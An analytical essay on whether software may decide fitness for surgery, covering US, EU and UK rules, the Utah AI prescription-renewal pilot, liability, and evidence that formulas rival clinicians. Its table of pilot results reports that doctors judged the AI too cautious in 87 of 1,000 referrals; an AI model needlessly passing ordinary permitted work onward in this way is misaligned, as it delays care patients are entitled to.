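American hospitals must meet federal conditions to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. One condition, 42 CFR 482.52, lists who may give an anaesthetic: anaesthetists, other doctors, certain dentists, oral surgeons and podiatrists, nurse anaesthetists, and anaesthesiologist's assistants. Someone on that list must complete and document an evaluation of the patient within 48 hours before surgery, according to the text on FindLaw. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile has the same wording as of February 2026.

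The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explains how inspectors should read the rule in its *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2011), which divides the evaluation into two parts.

| Only within the last 48 hours | Up to 30 days before surgery, then reviewed within the last 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Review of medical, anaesthetic, drug and allergy history | Risk grade, such as the ASA class |
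| Interview, if the patient's condition allows | Possible problems, such as a difficult airway or an infection |
| Examination | Extra tests and specialists' opinions |
| | Anaesthetic plan, and discussion of its risks and benefits |

If Mrs Hall were in an American hospital, software could process her notes three weeks before the operation, suggest class III and draft a plan. A qualified person would still have to talk to her, examine her and check the draft in the two days before surgery. Doctors can generally delegate tasks, but CMS lets them delegate this evaluation only to someone qualified to give anaesthetics. Software is not on CMS's list of those who qualify, so a hospital could not file the software's output as the evaluation.

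The rule does not limit how far the evaluator may rely on software, and inspectors may be unable to tell how much the evaluator relied on it. They sample patients' records to see whether a qualified person covered each element in time. Mrs Hall's record could look much the same whether the anaesthetist thought hard about her or accepted the software's draft.

The larger gap is that this condition does not cover patients who never reach the operating theatre. The guidelines require an evaluation for each patient who receives a general, regional or monitored anaesthetic. If software took Mrs Hall off the surgical list three weeks earlier, she would receive no anaesthetic, so the condition would not require anyone qualified to have seen her. It can therefore help prevent patients from being wrongly cleared for surgery, but not from being wrongly refused it. State licensing and negligence law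 might still protect her.

Under *42 CFR 482.51* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital's medical staff may adopt a policy that exempts specific patients from a comprehensive history and examination before certain outpatient procedures. Those patients still need an assessment after they register. A hospital might use a model to help identify them, but the medical staff would have to adopt the policy.

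American professional bodies disagree about who should be allowed to do the evaluation and who should supervise them. Nurse anaesthetists normally work under the supervision of the operating practitioner or an anaesthetist, although a state's governor can opt out of physician supervision. AANA, which represents about 88% of the country's nurse anaesthetists, has asked the government to drop the supervision requirement. This would give nurse anaesthetists more authority, but a person would still be in charge of the evaluation.

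### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Under a 2016 law, some decision support software is not a medical device at all, so it needs no FDA authorisation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four tests, and software must pass all of them to escape regulation:

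1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and is "not intended to replace or direct" that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

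The third test matters most for assessing fitness for surgery. Software can pass if it lists options, but not if it gives a specific treatment instruction. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease also failed, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency relaxed its approach in January 2026. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, describes this as a softer position on single recommendations within the same overall approach.

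Two of the FDA's new examples resemble preoperative assessment. One is software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning and for discussion with the patient. The other assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon. A health professional reviews the output of both, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for either.

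The guidance does not mention bowel surgery, but its examples suggest how the FDA would treat several kinds of tool.

| Software | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-year mortality calculator for planned bowel surgery, using ordinary clinical facts | Enforcement discretion | Resembles the lung transplant example |
| Model that reads Mrs Hall's heart tracing | Device | Analyses a signal |
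| Model that uses live readings to call for immediate help | Device | Leaves too little time to check the output |
| Language model that writes "fit to proceed" | Device, unless proceeding is the only appropriate option | Gives a directive |
| Chatbot that advises patients directly | Device | Does not advise a health professional |

The exception in the fourth row would cover easy cases better than hard ones. On fitness alone, going ahead may be the only sensible option for a healthy 34-year-old with a damaged knee. Mrs Hall has several reasonable options, so a system that picked one for her would be directing her clinicians' judgement.

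A machine-learning model can also fail the fourth test if its supplier discloses too little. The FDA describes a hypothetical breast-screening tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool would still count as a device because clinicians could not see which facts it used, whether its training and validation data were independent, or what had influenced a particular recommendation. The agency cites automation bias as a reason for this test, since clinicians may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers both errors more likely when a decision is urgent, so a tool for emergency laparotomy is more likely to face the device requirements than one for a clinic.

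If software is classed as a medical device, its manufacturer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective for its intended use. This does not reserve the decision for a clinician, because the FDA could in principle authorise software that gives a directive. The guidance is also non-binding, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy, as it did this year. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues warn in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* that regulators have not evaluated general-purpose chatbots as clinical decision support, although a surgeon can easily ask one for advice.

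### State laws, and Utah's exception

State laws on AI in medicine vary widely. A 2025 Illinois law comes close to banning AI outright, but only in psychotherapy, where AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently. California's Senate Bill 1120, which applies to health insurers, allows only a licensed professional to refuse or delay cover because care is not medically necessary. Software alone could not refuse to pay for Mrs Hall's operation on that ground, but the law does not govern a hospital's judgement of her fitness. Texas's Senate Bill 1188 lets practitioners use AI to support diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

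Utah, by contrast, has let software act in place of a clinician. In January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah granted the waiver through a state programme for "regulatory mitigation", and the agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), lasts 12 months.

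The system asks the patient clinical questions, reviews the prescription history, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. That result is weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals.

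In the pilot's first phase, a doctor still reviews every decision before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors would review decisions afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that overseeing refills was a task for licensed practitioners. A day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused to stop the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every refill.

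The first five months of results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, show what the change to the second phase might mean. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages give roughly these numbers:

| AI's choice | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a blood test |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 thought the AI too cautious |

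If the AI and the doctors behaved the same way in the second phase, about 65 prescriptions per 1,000 requests would go to the pharmacy before a doctor asked for more information. Many of those renewals might be harmless, and the published results do not show how many patients they would have harmed. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered a related weakness, examining whether the pilot should depend on access to a patient's existing health record.

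Utah's pilot shows that a government can waive a rule that reserves a task for clinicians. Doing the same for fitness for surgery would be harder. A state can relax its own licensing law, but the Medicare condition is federal, and the only exemption available to states concerns the supervision of nurse anaesthetists. A hospital could not replace the 48-hour evaluation with software unless federal rules changed or the hospital left Medicare.

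### European rules on devices, oversight and automated decisions

In the European Union, a manufacturer's statement of intended use largely determines whether software is a medical device and how strict the rules for it are. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

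If a manufacturer claimed that its tool could decide who should have surgery, there would be a strong case for putting the tool in one of the higher classes. The manufacturer of AIDPRO-CRC's model excludes that decision from the model's intended use, which may make a lower class easier to justify. The exclusion limits what the company can claim about the model, but it doesn't limit how surgeons use it.

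The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and ignore or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

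Neither article requires a clinician to make each decision. When a system is used to identify people from biometric data, Article 14 requires two people to confirm the result before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for medicine. A hospital could therefore meet the duty with a system that sorted patients automatically, as long as trained staff could monitor it and step in. Other laws might still prevent this.

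The duty is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Data protection law is stricter and already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a patient cancer surgery would almost certainly have such an effect. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data. The patient must give explicit consent, or a law must permit the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, and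 both cases require safeguards.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". It does not apply if Mrs Hall's surgeon reads her notes, considers the model's estimate and then decides. But if the surgeon signs whatever the software recommends, Mrs Hall could argue that the surgeon had no meaningful part in the decision.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice strengthens that argument. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a person a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that the person would repay it. The agency said that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the number was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a surgical risk score could count as the decision if surgeons almost always refused patients above a certain figure.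 But the ruling concerned credit, and a court might view a surgeon's separate examination of the patient differently.

### Consent and delegation in the United Kingdom

British law reserves part of the fitness decision for the conversation between doctor and patient. The leading case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, so there was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because serious injury to the baby was much less likely. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

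The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". Even with an accurate estimate of Mrs Hall's risk of death, her surgeon would therefore have to talk to her to find out what she needs to hear.

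A patient cannot use *Montgomery* to demand an operation. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable. They need not offer one they consider unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. This leaves an important part of the fitness decision with the surgeon and anaesthetist. If they left out surgery because of a model's estimate, a court would still ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported that decision.

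The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, turns these duties into professional rules. Its *Decision making and consent* (2020) allows a doctor to delegate part of the process to someone who is suitably trained, knows enough about the treatment and has the skill to discuss it. The doctor remains responsible for making sure the patient has had the information, time and support to decide, and has consented before treatment starts.

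The GMC wrote these conditions for people. A chatbot could explain what a bowel resection involves, and a hospital might treat it as an interactive leaflet. But a chatbot is not a registered professional and cannot accept professional responsibility, so the doctor would still have to check that Mrs Hall had understood. NHS England's ban on non-clinical staff making clinical decisions alone also applies to people, and does not mention software that might do the same work.

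In Britain, software that calculates an individual patient's risk is usually a medical device, but older classification rules have put much of it in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. Manufacturers must also meet the NHS clinical safety standard DCB0129, and NHS organisations that use their systems must meet DCB0160. Both must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The officer approves how a hospital uses the system but does not review each patient's result.

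British law on automated decisions has also moved away from the EU's wording. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. An anaesthetist who signed hundreds of results without reading the notes would probably fail that test. The Act also keeps tighter limits for decisions that use health data.

### What anaesthetic and surgical bodies expect

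Professional bodies describe the clinician's role more directly than most laws do. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Basic Standards for Preanesthesia Care* makes an anaesthetist responsible for determining the patient's medical status and planning the anaesthetic. The European guideline by Lamperti and colleagues calls the anaesthetist's role essential, particularly for getting a broad view of the patient's condition, coordinating care and helping the patient reach an informed decision.

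The European guideline allows for software in the first of these tasks. It says new technology will make risk assessment faster and more precise, and will support a personal plan that clinicians then agree with the patient. It also forecasts a shortage of more than 20,000 anaesthetists in Europe by 2040. If that proves right, hospitals will have a growing incentive to let software handle more of the assessment, and the guideline does not set a limit on how much.

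Surgeons in interview studies took a similar view, generally accepting that final responsibility for the patient stayed with them. Hashimoto and colleagues cite these studies in a paper on the website of an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons. They also want surgeons to know an AI tool well enough to explain its role to the patient, and to discuss what would happen without it.

A court deciding whether an anaesthetist acted reasonably can use these documents as evidence of what the profession expects. They are not statutes, though, so a hospital that departed from one would not automatically break the law.

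### Liability for a wrong output

The legal tests for negligence are the same whether or not a clinician used AI. To win a claim, a patient must normally show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and caused harm by doing so. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, provided it withstands logical scrutiny.

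Suppose software estimates Mrs Hall's risk of death at 0.5%, her anaesthetist books no critical care bed, and her heart fails on the ward. If her notes clearly recorded heart failure, a competent anaesthetist would have questioned the estimate, and following it would probably be negligent. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blamed a tool. Judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software or guidelines, and have said that doctors must verify critical information themselves.

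The answer could be different if the error was hidden. The software might have used another patient's blood results without showing them, so that no competent anaesthetist would have noticed. The anaesthetist might then not be negligent, and Mrs Hall's family would seek compensation from the hospital or the manufacturer.

If the anaesthetist rejects the wrong figure and books the bed, the patient comes to no harm and has nothing to claim for. The legal position is uncertain if the anaesthetist rejects a figure that turns out to be right. Suppose the software warns of a 15% risk, the anaesthetist overrides it, and the patient dies. Because few hospitals use such tools routinely, a court would probably still ask whether the anaesthetist's own assessment was reasonable. If the tools become standard, ignoring a warning without giving a reason may come to look careless, but courts have not settled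 when that would happen.

Following standard care may also protect doctors less than they expect. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged doctors in invented cases. When the patient was harmed, doctors who had rejected AI advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame than those who had followed it. The survey may indicate how American jurors would react, but is not a legal precedent.

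Patients in England find it harder to sue over a false refusal, because they must usually prove that they would probably have done better with treatment. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment, and his estimated chance of surviving ten years fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, partly because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Mrs Hall would face the same difficulty if surgery would have given her a 40% chance of cure and a clinician refused it after reading a risk score carelessly. Many American states allow claims for a lost chance.

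Hospitals and developers can also be liable. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that a hospital could be negligent if it used a tool that was unsuitable for its patients, neglected updates or kept using a model that performed badly. A developer could be liable for a defective design, poor testing or failing to warn users of known limits. They acknowledge that formal precedent is scarce, so this is partly a forecast. A supplier may also use its contract to disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the supplier's losses.

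If a surgeon used AIDPRO-CRC's model to decide whether to operate, the manufacturer could answer a failure-to-warn claim by pointing out that the model's intended use explicitly excludes that decision. The surgeon would have to explain why it was reasonable to ignore the exclusion.

European patients will soon have another route to compensation under a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is otherwise likely to be sound. It will still be hard to prove that risk-prediction software is defective, because some patients whose risk it correctly estimates as low will die.

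Utah's pilot raises the question of who is accountable when no clinician has made the decision. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, Becker's Hospital Review reports, but insurance can pay a claim only after someone has established who is liable. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

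## Are there good reasons to keep the fitness decision with clinicians?

For most patients, there are good reasons to keep the fitness decision with clinicians. The decision depends on what the patient wants and on her outlook without surgery, a clinician can change the plan, and somebody must answer for the result. These reasons matter a great deal when the patient might be judged unfit, but little when a healthy patient is having a minor operation. Better prediction is not one of the reasons, because formulas have matched or beaten experts' predictions in most comparisons.

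### Two patients with the same risk

Suppose a surgeon proposes the same bowel operation to two patients, Mr Shaw and Mrs Reid. A well-calibrated model gives each an 8% risk of dying within 30 days. If they survive, each has a 20% chance of losing their independence and spending the rest of their life in a care home.

Mr Shaw has bowel cancer. He can expect to live about 18 months without the operation and about five years if he survives it. He wants as much time as he can get, and to him a year in a care home is worth 0.8 of a year at home. Mrs Reid has a large growth that may become cancer, but her lung disease will probably kill her first. She can expect to live three and a half years without the operation and four if she survives it. Above all, she wants to stay in her own house, and to her a year in a care home is worth 0.3 of a year at home.

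An expected value weights each possible result by its probability. Measured in years at home, the value of surgery is:

value = (1 − *r*) × *L* × (0.8 + 0.2*v*)

Here *r* is the risk of death, *L* is the number of years the patient can expect to live after surviving surgery, and *v* is what a year in a care home is worth to them. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the bracket are the chances of keeping and losing independence.

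| | Mr Shaw | Mrs Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death (*r*) | 8% | 8% |
| Years after surviving surgery (*L*) | 5 | 4 |
| Worth of a year in a care home (*v*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Value of surgery | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Value of no surgery | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Surgery is the better option for Mr Shaw but not for Mrs Reid, and the risk of death hardly affects either result. Mr Shaw would do better with surgery until his risk of death reached about 69%, while Mrs Reid would do slightly worse with it even if the operation could not kill her. Her result depends more on her priorities. If she minded a care home as little as he does, her two options would be almost equally good.

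The calculation leaves out a lot, including the pain of recovery and the strain on whoever has to help at home. It also assumes that only the average outcome matters. If Mr Shaw's granddaughter were getting married in six weeks, he might not accept an 8% chance of missing the wedding, however many years he stood to gain on average. The inputs are uncertain too, because the surgical scores do not estimate survival without an operation, and Mrs Reid might give a different value for life in a care home after visiting one.

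Software could do this arithmetic instantly, and a chatbot could ask the questions, but the risk estimate does not include the numbers that separate these two patients. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) make the same point about heart and chest operations in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. They argue that a predicted mortality of 20% cannot show that an operation is unacceptable until someone compares it with the risk of not operating, the other treatments and the patient's values. They worry that a score can become an "implicit veto", so that "high risk" turns into "not a candidate" without anyone justifying the step. A hospital that refused everyone with a predicted risk above 5% would reject Mr Shaw in this way. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, similarly warns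 that opaque or poorly calibrated models may lead surgeons to avoid operations they should perform.

Peterson and Pilkington (2025), in *Balancing Objectivity and Humanity*, describe a familiar situation in which two surgeons calculate the same risk score for the same patient, but only one offers surgery. They conclude that no clear standard exists for how much risk should rule a patient out. The example above suggests that no single cut-off could work, because one that suits Mr Shaw would be absurd for Mrs Reid.

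### What clinicians contribute besides a prediction

A model works from what somebody has recorded. Mrs Hall's notes might record that she lives with her daughter, but a clinician would have to talk to her to learn that the daughter is about to move abroad. Peterson and Pilkington list other facts that can affect the result of surgery but that risk tools usually omit, such as whether patients can get healthy food, how they cope with stress, and whether their religion allows a blood transfusion. An examination on the day can also show that the record is out of date, for instance if Mrs Hall's legs have swollen since her last appointment.

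A model that gives the same estimate for every surgeon at a hospital leaves out differences between surgeons. Peterson and Pilkington cite research suggesting that a surgeon's skill may explain up to about a quarter of the variation in outcomes, though researchers still debate the figure. In their view, a patient is fit or unfit for an operation by a particular surgeon at a particular place and time. Surgeons in one interview study said they already considered their own comfort with a procedure and would refer a patient to a colleague with better results.

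Consent is another reason to involve a clinician. The law requires a conversation about risks and alternatives, and there is some evidence that the conversation changes decisions. Chisnall and Simpson report that when doctors and patients decide together, patients choose planned surgery less often and there is less conflict over the decision. This suggests that some patients would otherwise agree to operations they do not really want.

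However, consent protects the patient's authority more than the clinician's. Leivaditis and colleagues say that clinicians must judge whether an output applies to this patient, explain their reasoning and recognise when something has gone wrong, while the patient alone has authority over her values and over accepting or refusing treatment. If Mrs Reid says no, neither her surgeon nor a model can overrule her, but the clinician does decide which operations to offer.

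Patients may also care how much AI contributed. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey of 1,000 people, who thought it more important to be told about AI in diagnosis when it had contributed to the doctor's decision. Answers varied with age, sex and income, so the survey does not show that patients in general want AI kept out.

A patient who is refused surgery also needs someone to question. If a surgeon tells Mr Shaw that he is unfit, he can ask why, correct a mistake in his notes, seek a second opinion or complain to the regulator. A language model can also produce reasons, but it has no medical registration that a regulator could take away. *Beyond EuroSCORE II*, a paper on risk scores in heart and chest surgery, argues that AI output should be advisory for this reason. When a prediction shapes a decision, it may be unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is responsible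 for a bad result.

Finally, a model that predicts the risk of one operation can help decide for or against that operation, but a clinician can also suggest alternatives. A surgeon might suggest that Mrs Reid instead have regular camera tests to see whether the growth changes. Chisnall and Simpson describe a frail 85-year-old man with bowel cancer, anaemia, and heart and lung disease, who falls often and needs daily carers. They would send him to a clinic for older surgical patients, which could treat his anaemia and other conditions and explain what recovery would involve before he decided whether to have surgery. If a hospital simply classified him as unfit, he might never get that treatment or the chance to decide.

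### The evidence that formulas beat experts

The main objection to relying on clinicians is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas. He counted one as a win for the experts, although a flaw in its statistics meant it should have been a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole.

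| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert clearly better | 8 |

"Clearly better" meant a difference about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and they never had less. Their experience and training made little difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

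Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that every patient is unique. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. Her doctor replies that statistics are irrelevant because nobody else is exactly like her, and she would be right to find this evasive. Grove and Meehl are equally critical of doctors who say that a formula from elsewhere may not suit their own clinic. They call clinical experience "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence", and these doctors have rarely kept a record of how often their own predictions come true.

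Clinicians often respond that they can spot the exceptional case. In Meehl's own example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts too often think they have found such an exception. Suppose a formula and an anaesthetist each predict whether 1,000 patients will have a complication, and they disagree about 100 of them. One of the two must be right each time, so if the anaesthetist were right about 60 of the 100, she would make 20 more correct predictions than the formula. Since experts rarely beat formulas overall, most of their departures from the formula cannot be improvements.

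Grove and Meehl see a gap in this argument. Many disagreements arise because experts weigh the same facts inconsistently, and these errors could hide a smaller number of justified exceptions. They therefore advise experts to override a formula occasionally, but only in very clear cases. They knew of no study that had tested this advice. For Mrs Hall, a heart attack last week that the software has not registered would clearly justify an override, but a vague feeling that she will be fine would not.

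The objection defeats the claim that clinicians should decide because they predict better. But the surgical evidence is less one-sided than that from the 136 studies. Peterson and Pilkington report that risk tools have not consistently outperformed surgeons, and in SNAP-2 clinicians ranked patients about as well as SORT did. These results seem to belong with the 64 studies that found little difference.

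SNAP-2 also found that clinicians' impressions added information to the score. This fits Grove and Meehl's view, because they allow a formula to include a skilled clinician's rating as one of its inputs, as the combined SNAP-2 model does. They reject the compromise in which people claim to use both methods without saying which prevails when they conflict. On this evidence, an anaesthetist should usually use the formula to combine the facts rather than adjust its result afterwards by feel.

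The research is about prediction, though, and a decision also depends on values. Grove and Meehl are right that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. But even a perfect prediction of Mrs Reid's next four years would not show how much she minds living in a care home.

Leivaditis and colleagues accept part of the objection. They argue that if a well-tested model consistently outperforms unaided judgement, a surgeon who ignores it because they prefer to rely on personal experience may be failing the patient. They want a model's influence to depend on how well researchers have tested it, how well it performs for patients like the one being assessed, and whether it suits the hospital.

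### When clinicians disagree

It is harder to argue that clinicians' judgement deserves special protection if they often reach different answers about the same patient. Anaesthetists disagree about ASA class, and Lin and colleagues note that surgeons may choose lower classes than anaesthetists do. Whether Mr Shaw gets his operation might depend on which doctor he sees. Some of the reasons Peterson and Pilkington suggest for such differences, including a surgeon's schedule and fear of being sued, have little to do with the patient.

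Other differences between surgeons' decisions are legitimate. A surgeon who has done an operation 500 times and one who has done it 20 times could disagree about whether to perform it, and each could be right for their own level of experience. Two patients with the same illness may also want different things. Software that gave every surgeon the same answer would remove justified variation along with the unjustified kind.

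Clinicians given the same risk estimate may still make different decisions. Peterson and Pilkington cite a study in which data from a risk tool made surgeons' estimates more accurate but did not change how likely they were to recommend an operation. The surgeons may have had good reasons that the tool did not measure, or they may have stuck to their habits. Peterson and Pilkington say they have no data to decide between explanations of this kind.

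I think disagreement among clinicians is a good reason to show them all the same estimate and ask them to explain their decisions. It is a weaker reason to replace them, because someone would still have to choose which view the software should adopt.

### Signing off without real control

A rule that a clinician must decide achieves little if the clinician only signs what the software produces. It may even do harm by hiding how little control the clinician has. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

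One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

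In June 2023 The Straits Times reported that Singapore General Hospital was using CARES-ML, a model it had developed from the records of nearly 100,000 patients, in all its surgical risk assessments. Doctors could change the predicted risk level only within a certain distance of the model's prediction, but they remained responsible for what happened to the patient. Suppose such a system rated Mrs Hall as low-risk and let her anaesthetist raise the rating by only one level when he thought she needed two. If she then died on an ordinary ward, the record would show his name beside a rating he thought was too low. He could presumably still have booked her a critical care bed, since the limit applied only to the risk level, but he would have been arguing against the hospital's own system.

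Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, raise the related legal concern that clinicians may end up liable for errors over which they had limited control. In survey results described by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of doctors held the clinician responsible when an AI-assisted error occurred, while 32.9% and 43.8% held the software's vendor responsible.

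An ethics paper, *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, describes the position of a clinician whose hospital tells her to check the software because it makes mistakes, but also tells her that it can detect things she cannot. If the software's reasoning is hidden, she cannot tell a mistake from an insight, yet she is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a right one. The paper argues that a clinician who carries all the responsibility would be justified in refusing to use the software, which would deny patients any benefit from it.

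Even clinicians who try to check an AI's answers may miss many of its errors. In a study that Leivaditis and colleagues describe, surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. The surgeons had apparently accepted some reasoning because it sounded plausible. In another study, AI help raised 40 clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing a knee injury from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

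These findings are evidence against approving AI output without scrutiny, not against human judgement. The knee study shows that clinicians with AI can do much better than clinicians without it, even though they miss some of its errors. Removing the clinician would not settle who is responsible for those errors, and it would leave the patient with nobody to question. Leivaditis and colleagues propose making developers responsible for a model's design and testing, hospitals for checking and monitoring it locally, and clinicians for applying it to individual patients.

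That reply works only if clinicians have time to judge. An anaesthetist who must approve 60 assessments in two hours has two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the notes. If a hospital cannot give clinicians more time, it would be more honest to say that the software decides and to make the hospital accountable for those decisions. Clinicians also need practice at judging. Leivaditis and colleagues suggest that trainees who always see the software's answer first may never learn to challenge it, although they acknowledge there is little direct evidence of this yet.

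### The cost of making patients wait

Keeping decisions with clinicians also takes up their time, which makes patients wait longer. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a study of AI in pathology, reports that people involved in the service wanted others to recognise that failing to automate causes harm when staff are overburdened. The pathologists in the study thought it important to automate straightforward cases, provided the AI referred unusual ones to a specialist.

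Suppose a clinic has 600 patients to assess each month and 100 hours of senior anaesthetists' time. If every patient needs a 15-minute senior review, the anaesthetists can see 400, and the queue grows by 200 a month. If half of the patients are low-risk and skip the review, the anaesthetists can see the other 300 for 20 minutes each. In this clinic, requiring a senior review for everyone would harm the sickest patients most, because they would wait longer and have shorter reviews.

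The gain is smaller if delays are not caused by a shortage of clinicians' time. Many of the postponements in the English cancellation study happened because a test or specialist's opinion was missing, and faster clearance would not have produced either. AI also does not always save time, as the PEACH trial found. Where a staff shortage does cause the delay, the objection is sound for easy cases. It does not justify handing the hard cases to software, because the clinic wanted to free its anaesthetists for those cases.

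Hospitals already accept this reasoning, since they use questionnaires and nurses to clear many low-risk patients without an in-depth assessment by a doctor.

The best reply is to concede the point and look at what makes the present arrangement acceptable. Clinicians wrote the rules behind the questionnaire, and anyone can read them. The nurse is a registered professional who can notice when an answer makes no sense. An anaesthetist also meets the patient before the operation and can still stop it. If software worked within the same limits, it would be odd to forbid it from doing what a paper form does now. However, Chisnall and Simpson warn that digital assessment can disadvantage people who have no suitable device or struggle to use one, so a hospital would need to keep another route for them.

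### Which reasons would survive better AI?

Some reasons for reserving the decision depend on the limits of today's software. Others would remain if a model predicted every outcome perfectly.

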